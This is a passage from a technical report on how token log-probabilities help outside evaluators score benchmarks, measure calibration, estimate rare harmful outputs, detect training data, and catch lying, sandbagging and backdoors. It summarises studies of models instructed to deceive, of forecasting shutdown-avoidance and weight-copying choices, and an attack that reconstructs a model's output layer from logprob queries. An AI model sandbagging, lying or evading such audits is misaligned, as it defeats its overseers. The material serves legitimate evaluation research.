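The last row uses pointwise mutual information, which measures how much the question raises an answer's probability. Here the question makes the fork answer about 148 times as likely and the ladle answer about 8,100 times as likely.

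No correction for answer length suits every benchmark. According to *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for running benchmarks, the widely used LM Evaluation Harness generally reports accuracy both with raw scores and with scores divided by the number of characters. *OLMES* objects that the second method can favour "yes" over "no" just because "yes" is longer. If a model gives "no" a probability of 0.55 and "yes" 0.45, the log-probabilities per character are −0.30 and −0.27, so "yes" wins. Dividing by length also doesn't always remove length bias. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that scores on HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark, still correlated with answer length after being divided by the number of bytes.

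The format of the question also affects the results. In the cloze format, the prompt leaves out the answer options, and the evaluator scores the full text of each one. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options, and the evaluator scores only the letters "A", "B", "C" and "D". *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) ranked six Norwegian models with two setups that differed in format, length correction and several other choices. The rankings were largely reversed, with a rank correlation of −0.6 (1 means the same order and −1 the exact opposite). Across the paper's wider tests, the cloze format gave a clearer signal for small models, while the letter format became more competitive for larger ones.

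Likelihood scores also differ from the scores of generated answers, because a model that writes freely can give an answer that isn't on the list, work through the problem first, or reply in a form the grading software cannot read. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found that models could often pick the correct answers on popular benchmarks without seeing the questions, and that multiple-choice results agreed poorly with human grading. The paper recommends having the model write an answer and a second model compare it with a reference answer. Likelihood scoring takes less compute, though. According to *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), it needs one pass through the model for each candidate answer, while generating an answer needs one pass for every token.

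Restrictions on logprobs can force evaluators to mix the two methods. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, scored open-weight models by likelihood and closed models by their generated text, because the closed models' probabilities were unavailable. Any gap in scores between the two groups therefore partly reflects the scoring method. A top-k list is usually enough for the letter format, but the cloze format requires scores for text the evaluator supplies, which OpenAI's echo option once provided. Tests of whether a text was in a model's training data often use the same kind of score.

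### Removing sampling noise

A model that answers a question correctly 70% of the time will score 1 on some runs and 0 on others. An evaluator who can read the 0.7 directly avoids this noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates how much this helps by splitting the variance of a benchmark score into two parts:

variance of the average score = (variance between questions + average variance within a question) / number of questions

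The variance of a benchmark score has two parts. The first arises because the benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have contained. The second comes from sampling the model's answers. Averaging K answers to each question divides the second part by K, and using the probability of the correct answer as the score eliminates it.

In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12 and the average variance within a question is 1/6. Sampling K answers multiplies the total variance by (1 + 2/K) / 3, compared with sampling one. For a benchmark of 1,000 questions, this gives the following standard errors:

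| Method | Variance, relative to one answer | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One answer per question | 1 | 1.58 points |
| 2 answers | 0.67 | 1.29 points |
| 4 answers | 0.50 | 1.12 points |
| 20 answers | 0.37 | 0.96 points |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.33 | 0.91 points |

Reading probabilities therefore gives the same precision as tripling the number of questions. The advantage can be larger when an evaluator compares two models on the same questions. If the models' probabilities have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference on each question is 5/12 with one sampled answer from each model and 1/12 with probabilities, which is five times smaller. (Miller prints 1/9 for the second figure, which is a slip.)

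Setting the temperature to 0 also makes the answers repeatable, but Miller advises against it. On a true-or-false test, it rounds a 0.51 probability of a correct answer up to 1 and a 0.49 probability down to 0, which triples the variance between questions in the example above. It can also bias the result. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the average score rises from 2/3 to 3/4 although the model has not improved.

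### Checking confidence

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Evaluators usually measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, they sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers a probability of 0.9 and gets four of them right, and it gives the other five 0.6 and gets two right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.1 and 0.2, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), is 0.225. Lower scores are better on both measures.

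AUROC instead measures how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. Of the 24 pairs in the example, the right answer has higher confidence in 12 and the same confidence in 10, so the AUROC is (12 + 10/2)/24, or 0.71. Lowering every confidence by 0.15 would cut the ECE to 0.05 and leave the AUROC unchanged. An evaluator can therefore correct uniform overconfidence this way, but not a poor ranking.

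Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, checked the reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none. They also note that training a raw model to be an assistant harms calibration even when it improves accuracy.

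Without logprobs, an evaluator can ask the model to state its confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 frontier models this way. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several had worse Brier scores than a calibrated random guesser would get.

A model's stated confidence is a different measurement from its token probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared the two on four models without reasoning, using two multiple-choice benchmarks. Token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for numerical stated confidence. In a later step, the model chose whether to show its answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct.

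The difference between stated confidence and token probability may matter most outside English. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on exam questions in African languages and English. In the African languages, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. In English the two were about equal. Both errors in the African languages are large, but an evaluator who had only the stated confidence would have overestimated the calibration error of the models' token probabilities.

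Token probabilities do not always outperform stated confidence, because they depend on the text that comes before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) measured the token probabilities of fixed answers from five open models on four datasets in different contexts. Their average AUROC was 0.568 when the answers followed a bare question and 0.757 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them. Stated confidence fell between the two, at 0.702. An API that returns logprobs only for generated text provides the second measurement automatically, but an evaluator who scores supplied answers has to choose a context and report it.

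Evaluators can also combine token probabilities with the confidence a model states. Models tend to state the same few values, such as 95%, which leaves few possible thresholds for rejecting answers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) used the probabilities of the digits in the stated number to average over the numbers the model could have given. To reach 98% accuracy on the remaining answers, a user would have to reject 28.1% of the examples with this method, compared with 39.7% using the stated numbers alone.

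### Estimating rare behaviour

Estimating the probability of a rare behaviour by sampling takes many samples. If the behaviour has probability p, the relative standard error after n samples is √((1 − p) / (np)). For a probability of 1 in 10,000, reducing this error to 10% takes about a million samples.

An evaluator needs only one scored query to measure the probability of a specified string. If the string has 20 tokens with an average logprob of −0.46, its total logprob is −9.2, or a probability of about 1 in 10,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this method to forecast misuse. The team generated 100,000 queries seeking instructions for dangerous chemical and biological substances, and measured the probability that each query would produce a specified harmful sentence. Most of the team worked at Anthropic and could score chosen text on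 Claude models, which no customer can do.

Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test. In the simplest form of their method, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the negative logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The negative logarithm has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3, so the forecast is about 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 0.2%, for 10,000 queries and about 1.7% for 100,000. In practice, they fit a line to the ten highest values.

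Of the misuse forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts are sensitive to which queries happen to be in the small test, and they assume that real users' queries resemble the test queries.

The probability of a specified sentence is also only a proxy, since the model could give the same instructions in other words. To cover other wordings, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 outputs from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each of 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts still worked, but each query required at least 100 generated answers instead of one pass through the model.

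Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often a model misbehaves, without fixing the wording of the harmful output. The evaluator draws outputs from an altered model that misbehaves more often. They then weight each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model misbehaves half the time and each harmful output has a weight of 0.0002, then 500 samples contain about 250 harmful outputs. The estimated rate of misbehavior is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

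Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, matched brute-force estimates this way with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also showed that one answer per query is a poor safety test. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries. When sampled 10,000 times per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

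Computing the weights requires the original model's probability for text that another model wrote, so logprobs for the original model's own output are not enough. Angell and colleagues also made their altered models by changing the original's internal activations, which requires white-box access. An evaluator who can get logprobs for supplied text could try sampling from a different model instead, but the weights would vary wildly unless the two models behaved similarly.

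Estimating even rarer events has mostly required access to the model's weights. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random inputs would make a given token the model's top choice. They tested models with one, two and four layers on eight kinds of input, using tokens whose true probabilities, measured with about 4.3 billion samples, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 model calls, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, ahead of methods that fit a distribution to the model's activations or logits and extrapolate into its tail.

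These results are hard to apply directly to an audit. The method often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and Wu and Hilton corrected the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real evaluator would not have. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced this correction with a measure of error that stays finite when an estimate is zero. They found that the best method depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. When underestimates were much worse, a method that tended to overestimate could perform best.

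Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probability of rare events in whole outputs rather than single tokens. They trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often and used it for importance sampling. When the event was the appearance of certain tokens, with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, this method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. The largest model tested had about 2.6 billion parameters.

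### What a chain of thought changes

The main objection to all these uses is that the strongest models now reason before they answer. If r is the model's written reasoning, called its chain of thought, and a is an answer, the probability an evaluator wants is

P(a | question) = sum over all r of P(r | question) × P(a | question, r)

One run gives P(a | question, r), the probability of answer a given the question and the single reasoning chain r that the model wrote. *LUMOS* (2026), a method for tracing what models know to their training data, computes answer probabilities for reasoning questions this way. P(a | question) is a sum over all possible chains, which are far too many to compute, so the evaluator must sample them.

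Logprobs save few runs if the model's reasoning settles the answer. The earlier model concludes "yes" in 70% of its runs and "no" in 30%, and then gives its conclusion a probability of 0.99. A single sampled answer has a variance of 0.212, and the probability read from a single run has a variance of 0.202. Estimating the overall chance of "yes" to within 5 percentage points (one standard error) therefore takes about 85 runs with text alone and 81 with logprobs. The saving is large only if the model remains undecided after reasoning. If half the runs left "yes" at 0.8 and the other half at 0.6, reading probabilities would cut the variance by 95%.

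Calibration can be measured before or after a model reasons. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence before reasoning estimates how likely the model is to solve the problem, while confidence afterwards estimates how likely its particular answer is to be right. Both are worth measuring, but an evaluator who confuses them will misjudge the model.

The probabilities of the reasoning may help with the second question. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found lower calibration error on maths problems when it used the probabilities of the whole written solution instead of the final answer alone, though the difference was not always statistically clear. But in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), confidence computed from token logprobs stayed above 0.8 whether the answer was right or wrong, and its calibration worsened as the reasoning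 continued. Agreement among five samples varied more, from 0.14 to 0.75, but it was not well calibrated either.

A reasoning model can also state its confidence at the end, and the evaluator can read the probabilities of the digits. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) takes the possible first digits after the decimal point and averages the midpoints of their ranges, weighted by each digit's probability. If the model gives "9" a probability of 0.6 and "8" a probability of 0.4, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85, or 0.91. This method achieved an AUROC of 0.836 on familiar kinds of question, before any training to improve it. It would need only a short top-k list, but OpenAI's API does not return one while a model is reasoning.

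Long agent tasks are even harder to evaluate with token probabilities. An agent that spends hours fixing software has no short answer to score, and its success depends on files, programs and websites as well as the text it writes. Importance sampling also becomes unstable over long outputs, because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. If one model's probability is 10% higher than the other's at every token, the weight differs from 1 by a factor of about 14,000 after 100 tokens.

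An evaluator can still measure a single decision within such a task, for example by stopping the agent at a fixed point in its transcript and reading the probability of a dangerous next action. This works if the model chooses without further reasoning. Jones and colleagues did something similar with multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying a model's weights elsewhere. They varied the system prompt 100,000 ways and forecast the highest probability of the bad choice with an average error of 0.05. But they warn that a model's multiple-choice answers might not match its behaviour in open-ended situations.

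Likelihood scoring remains useful for models that have not yet had assistant training and for any model with its reasoning turned off, but the results apply to the model in that setting. GPT-6 Sol with reasoning set to "none" may be much less capable than the same model with reasoning on, so a low score without reasoning would be weak evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability even with reasoning on.

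### Can more samples replace logprobs?

For ordinary benchmark scores, evaluators can largely replace logprobs with repeated sampling. In Miller's example, 20 answers per question bring the variance to within 10% of what logprobs achieve, so a 1,000-question test takes 20,000 short answers. A funded evaluator can afford this, but it may exceed the limits on an account. Charnock and colleagues note that rate limits on the public product may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. For reasoning models and agents, Miller recommends repeated sampling anyway.

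Sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability a model assigns to text the evaluator supplies. A 100-token paragraph might have a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, and no feasible number of samples would reproduce it.

The number of samples an evaluator needs to measure rare behaviour depends on the precision required. If 10,000 samples contain no failures, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. This may be enough to decide whether a model needs more work, but it is weak reassurance for a service that handles billions of messages a day. Estimating a rate near 1 in 10,000 to within 10% for each of 1,000 queries would take a billion samples.

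Better sampling can reduce that number without logprobs. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pauses the model partway through its answers, makes extra copies of the openings that look most likely to lead to the rare event, and adjusts the weights so that the estimate stays unbiased. Suppose 1 opening in 100 looks dangerous, and 1 in 100 of those leads to harm. If all the dangerous openings are equally likely to lead to harm, estimating the two rates separately takes about 40,000 samples for a 10% relative error, instead of a million.

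Liu and colleagues use the model's internal representations to find promising openings, but their proof allows any grouping of them, including one based on the text alone. An evaluator without logprobs could therefore use the method if the API let the model continue from a partly written answer. Poorly chosen openings would not bias the estimate but could lose most of the savings.

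## Can evaluators test for training data without full probabilities?

Most tests for training data can run without the full distribution, but they need the probability of every token in a text that the evaluator supplies. GPT-6, Claude and the newest Grok models do not return those probabilities. Even when the probabilities are available, the tests do little better than guessing on ordinary web text, though they work well on some benchmark questions.

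Testing whether a text was in a model's training data is called membership inference. Texts in the training data are called members, and all others are called non-members. The evaluator computes a score for a text and classifies the text as a member if the score passes a threshold.

Evaluators test for training data partly because a high benchmark score means little if the model was trained on the questions, a problem known as contamination. Such tests also matter in copyright disputes. Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, point out that publishers who sue a developer must show that it used their work, while the developer may need to show that it did not. Companies that buy a model may also want to know whether it was trained on personal or confidential records, or whether the developer kept a promise to leave a dataset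 out.

### The scores and the access they need

The simplest score is the average loss, which is the average logprob of a text's N tokens with the sign reversed:

loss = −(1/N) × sum over all tokens of log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

Training lowers a model's loss on the texts it is trained on, so a low loss suggests that a text was in the training data. But the loss is also low for any text that is easy to predict, such as a list of the months.

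Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, reasoned that an unseen text tends to contain a few very surprising words and a familiar one fewer. Their Min-K% score therefore averages only the E tokens that make up the least likely K% of the text:

Min-K% = (1/E) × sum over the E least likely tokens of log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

A value of 20 for K worked best in their trials. A later version, Min-K%++, first adjusts each logprob for how predictable that position was:

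zₜ = (log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) − μₜ) / σₜ

It then averages the lowest K% of these adjusted values. μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the logprobs over the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. In the toy model, μ is −0.948 and σ is 0.785. If the text continues with "spoon", whose logprob is −3.44, the adjusted value z is about −3.17.

The loss and Min-K% need only one number per position, the probability of the token that comes next. Min-K%++ also needs the full distribution at every position. A top-k list would give a rough estimate of the mean log-probability μ, because unlikely tokens carry little weight in the mean. With top-2 output from the toy model, μ must lie between −0.96 and −0.88. But the list often omits the actual next token, and all three tests need its probability.

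### What a top-20 list cuts off

If a token is outside the top 20, at least 20 others are at least as likely, so its probability is at most 1/21, or about 4.8%. A top-20 list therefore omits only unlikely tokens, which are the ones that Min-K% averages. In one example from *Win-k* (2025), the logprobs within a single text range from −22 to 0. Shetty and colleagues found that the least likely tokens also gave the strongest evidence of training, and that this evidence weakened as they raised K.

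*Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (2024) suggests replacing each missing probability with a low constant. Suppose two passages have ten tokens each, and in both, the logprobs of the eight visible tokens add up to −6. The two hidden tokens have logprobs of −6 and −7 in passage A, and −10 and −14 in passage B. If the evaluator uses −8 for every hidden token, both passages total −22, although the true totals are −19 for A and −30 for B.

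| Score | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, true probabilities | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Min-20%, true probabilities | −6.5 | −12.0 |
| Average loss, with the constant | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Min-20%, with the constant | −8.0 | −8.0 |

Passage A looks much more like training data with the true probabilities, but the two passages score the same with the constant. The evaluator can still count the unlikely tokens in each passage but can't tell how unlikely they are.

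An API that scores only generated text also makes the test slow. The evaluator has to send the opening of the passage, read the list of top tokens for the next position, add the true next token and send it again, so a 500-token passage takes 500 requests. Prompt-token scores, which OpenAI's echo option supplied until 2023, give the logprobs of all 500 tokens in one request, however unlikely the tokens are. They are more useful for this test than any top-20 list, even if they come without logprobs for alternative tokens.

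### Why early results looked better than they were

Shi, Ajith and colleagues tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia pages about events. The members dated from before 2017, and the non-members dated from 2023 or later, too late for the models to have seen them. Min-K% had an average AUROC of 0.72. It reached 0.88 with a version of GPT-3 on snippets from books, where the non-members all came from first editions published in 2023.

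In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) got better results without querying a language model. They trained a simple classifier on the words in the WikiMIA texts, and it identified 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members. The best published test identified 43.2% at the same error rate, and checking only for recent dates in the text identified 52.3%. On the book snippets, the word classifier scored 0.914, so the earlier 0.88 is weak evidence of which books GPT-3 was trained on.

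Das and colleagues found the same flaw in all eight datasets they examined. Even research papers from consecutive months differed, with those from March 2023 about 25 times as likely as February's to contain terms such as "GPT-4". The problem has persisted. *FiMMIA* (2025) reports severe differences between members and non-members in most of the newer test sets it checked.

Careful cleaning can also create a difference between the training and held-out sets. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two rare documents that are near copies of each other. Cleaning removes one if both are in the training set, but keeps both if they are in the held-out set, because researchers compare that set only with the training set. In parts of MIMIR, a widely used test set with this kind of cleaning, a word classifier reached an AUROC of 0.86 in separating training documents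 from held-out ones.

### Results on matched texts

Wang and colleagues avoided these problems by using the order of training. The developers of the open Pythia models shuffled the training data and saved copies of each model during training. Texts used before and after a copy was saved therefore differ only by chance, and the copy was trained only on the earlier ones. On five models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.51 for the loss and between 0.49 and 0.50 for Min-K% and Min-K%++. None of the six tests they tried was clearly better than guessing.

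In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, an open model whose complete training data is public. They matched members and non-members by wording and, where possible, by date and quality, and confirmed that a word classifier could not tell the groups apart. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four model sizes. The Zlib test compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink that text.

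| Test | Needs at each position | First training stage | All stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zlib | Probability of the actual token | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | Probability of the actual token | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Average loss | Probability of the actual token | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Min-K%++ | Full distribution | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Three text-only tests | Generated text | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.52 |

Min-K%++, the test in the table that requires the most access, did worse than the plain loss. So there is no good evidence that the full distribution helps evaluators judge single texts when they already have the probabilities of the actual tokens.

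The tests succeeded mostly on purpose-built maths problems, where those that worked at all averaged 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else. Zlib reached 0.99 on the GSM8K problems with the largest OLMo 2 model. Repetition does not explain the gap, because tests reached 0.90 on one set of maths solutions that appeared only about 1.25 times in training, but 0.62 on web pages that appeared nine times.

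That is encouraging for contamination checks, but *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) tested 25 models and concluded that current methods cannot consistently verify whether a model trained on a benchmark. The methods also could not reliably identify which part of the benchmark the developer had used, which matters because many benchmarks include questions meant for training. Part of the disagreement arises because the researchers who calculated the AUROC figures already knew which texts were in the training data, whereas an auditor has to choose a threshold without knowing this for any text.

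These tests can also miss some forms of contamination. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that Min-K% and Min-K%++ work less well when the model was trained on a paraphrase of the question. According to *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), training an advanced reasoning model on benchmark questions with step-by-step reasoning leaves hardly any detectable evidence.

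Better access would not solve all of this, because models seem to retain little of a text they see only once. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained 128 reference models on random halves of a large pool of text, then compared the target model's loss on each text with the losses of reference models that had and had not seen it. With one pass through the data, the AUROC stayed below 0.7 at every size from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. When they trained a small model on half the data twice, the AUROC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. An outside evaluator could hardly repeat this attack on a commercial model, because it requires training 128 similar models.

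The tests work better on fine-tuned models, which developers have trained further on a small dataset. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for a small Qwen model fine-tuned on clinical notes. The method compares the probabilities of the least likely tokens before and after fine-tuning, so it would work much worse if evaluators could see only the 20 most likely tokens.

None of these figures proves that a model was trained on a particular article or book. To prove this, an evaluator would need to know how often the test wrongly flags similar texts that the developer did not use. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that nobody can measure this rate without a proper sample of such texts, and an author whose whole work is online may have no unused texts to provide.

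### Testing from generated text alone

Some tests need no probabilities. They give the model the start of a text and check how closely its continuations match the original. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) reports that such a test matched or beat tests with deeper access, but *FiMMIA* lists that paper's data among the datasets it checked for hidden differences.

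Niu, Ge and Huang (2026), in *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, instead estimate the missing probabilities. For each word of the text, they ask the model several times for the next word and count how often it gives the right one, with partial credit for words of similar meaning. They do this three times: with the text alone, after examples of known members and after examples of known non-members. If LL is the estimated average log-likelihood, the score is

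(LL after non-members − LL after members) / LL of the text alone

The AUROC was 0.910 for GPT-5-Chat, 0.782 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.663 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The test set is a successor to WikiMIA and may have the same problem with dates, which could inflate these results. The examples could make this worse by showing the model what old and new pages look like. On the original WikiMIA, the examples raised the AUROC for one Pythia model from 0.588 to 0.848, and mislabelling 6 of the 14 examples cut it to 0.487.

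A comparison on MIMIR is more useful because it shows how much of the signal sampling can recover, whatever that signal consists of. With the largest Pythia model tested, the method averaged 0.731, compared with 0.744 for the true loss. It needed 100 samples per word for each of the three conditions. With 10 samples, a word whose probability is 1% has about a 90% chance of never appearing, so taking few samples misses the least likely words, much as a top-20 list does.

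Cost is the main obstacle. On the commercial models, Niu and colleagues took 10 samples for each of 7,898 words under each of three conditions, which required 236,940 requests before retries. They paid between $78 and $267 per model to test fewer than 240 short texts. With prompt-token scores, the same three conditions would have taken fewer than 720 requests.

### Showing that a developer left data out

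A membership test that finds nothing does not show that a dataset was absent from training, since the test may have missed it. Shetty and colleagues designed another test, PRISM, to support a claim of absence. It ranks the documents in the dataset by their Min-K%++ scores under both the target model and an open reference model that was certainly not trained on them. Two models that were not trained on the documents tend to rank them similarly, because the same ones are hard for both to predict. Training a model on the documents changes its ranking. In one trial with Wikipedia pages, the rank correlation was 0.84 before such training and 0.25 after it.

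To judge whether the correlation is high enough, the evaluator trains a copy of the reference model on the dataset while also training it to imitate the target's probabilities. If the target's ranking agrees significantly better with the original reference model's ranking than with the copy's, the evaluator concludes that the developer did not use the data.

PRISM correctly ruled out training on eight datasets for four Pythia models, and it did not rule it out for a fifth model that had trained on all eight. But its results depend heavily on the reference model. With smaller reference models, PRISM wrongly ruled out training for the fifth model on three of the four datasets tested. It also assumes that a developer used either all of a dataset or none of it.

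PRISM needs the full probability distribution at every position, both to compute Min-K%++ and to train the copy. Training the copy is distillation, so a developer would have to hand over the kind of data a rival would want, though only for the documents in dispute.

### How much this adds to the case for access

Evaluators testing for training data have a reason to ask for prompt-token scores, but only a weak reason to ask for longer top-k lists. These scores help most with benchmark questions in a fixed format and with fine-tuned models. Even perfect access to the probabilities would rarely show whether a model was trained on a single news article among trillions of tokens.

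Prompt-token scores carry a security risk that a short top-k list without logit bias does not. An attacker could rebuild the logit vectors that reveal the output layer by sending one prompt many times, adding a different token at the end each time, and reading that token's logprob. At one logprob per request, finding a width of 2,048 would take about 4 million requests, while an evaluator checking a benchmark of 1,000 questions would need 1,000. A limit on requests could therefore stop the attack and still allow the test. A developer could also compute the scores itself.

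An evaluator who has legal powers or the developer's cooperation can do better by searching the training data. Shi, Xiang and colleagues built their test set this way, indexing everything OLMo 2 had trained on and looking up each candidate text's 13-token sequences. This finds copied passages directly and needs no access to the model, but it can miss paraphrases and depends on the developer supplying the complete data.

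## Do probabilities help find lies and hidden behaviour?

Probabilities help a little in finding lies and hidden behaviour, but in most published comparisons another kind of access helps more. Evaluators look for four main problems. A model may lie, which here means knowingly making a false statement. It may sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. It may contain a backdoor, a planted trigger that sets off behaviour the model otherwise doesn't show. Or it may have a goal that it denies when asked.

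A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer may still assign an unusually high probability to the correct one. Suppose the correct answer to a four-option question is B, and a model answers C, with probabilities of 0.60 for C, 0.30 for B and 0.05 each for A and D. Someone who reads only the text sees an ordinary mistake. If the model got 100 such questions wrong through pure ignorance, the correct answer would be its second choice about 33 times by chance. If the correct answer came second 95 times, an evaluator would have reason to suspect sandbagging, although facts the model had only half learned would produce a milder version of the same pattern.

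Repeated sampling would also reveal this, since 20 samples per question would include B about six times. Logprobs save work in cases like this, but they are essential only when the withheld answer has very little probability.

Some evidence of lying may never appear in a model's output. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) describes a test in which a Llama model had to lie about the capital of Australia in one word. The researchers applied the output layer to the model's intermediate activations, a technique known as the logit lens. A few tokens before the answer began, the probability was split among several false answers, including "New York", "Sydney" and "Perth". The model then answered "Melbourne". An API's logprobs start with the first token of the answer, so they would not show this earlier split.

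### Access, data and compute

Goyal and colleagues published the most detailed comparison of access levels in November 2026. They gave an auditor three resources: access to the model, data (the number of queries or transcripts) and compute (the size of the auditor's probe, here a small neural network). Access is cumulative, so a probe that reads hidden layers also reads the output. For each task they trained probes with every combination of resources, 64 times per combination, and looked for combinations that performed equally well. Where such combinations exist, an auditor who is refused one resource can make up for it with another.

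For one task, the auditor had to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Across 1,650 small classifiers, more access cut the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest probes, and larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. The gap is a property of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs.

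Access mattered much more for detecting manipulation. In this task, a dishonest developer receives a query and reports the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues built 1,500 small classifiers and always chose a substitute input that reversed the true prediction. Probes given only predictions had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries or parameters they had. Adding the logit raised the average AUROC by 0.08, adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, and adding the first hidden layer raised it by another 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. This brought the average to about 0.69, but that includes audits with a single query per model, where no level of access helped.

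How useful the logit was for detection depended on how the researchers chose the substitute. They normally picked one with a similar logit, so that the false response looked about as confident as the true one. When they instead took the nearest input with the opposite prediction, its logit was close to zero, and the logit alone gave near-perfect detection.

### Lies in four open models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues tested lie detection on transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public dataset. They used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral Small 3.1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. In these transcripts, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", and the system prompt contains an instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model followed an instruction to deceive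 and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right.

The probe received the user's message and the reply but not the system prompt. At the logprob level it also received eight numbers, including the average and lowest logprob in the reply and the average entropy, which measures how evenly the model spread its probability at each position. The table gives the largest probe's AUROCs, averaged over the four models.

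| What the probe reads | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | 0.698 | 0.863 |
| Text and logprob summary | 0.727 | 0.904 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.924 | 0.981 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.941 | 0.993 |

Logprobs added 0.029 with 100 transcripts and 0.041 with 3,000. More than half of each gain came from Mistral. With 3,000 transcripts, the gain was 0.085 for Mistral and 0.007 for Gemma. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average across the experiment, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. Using a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

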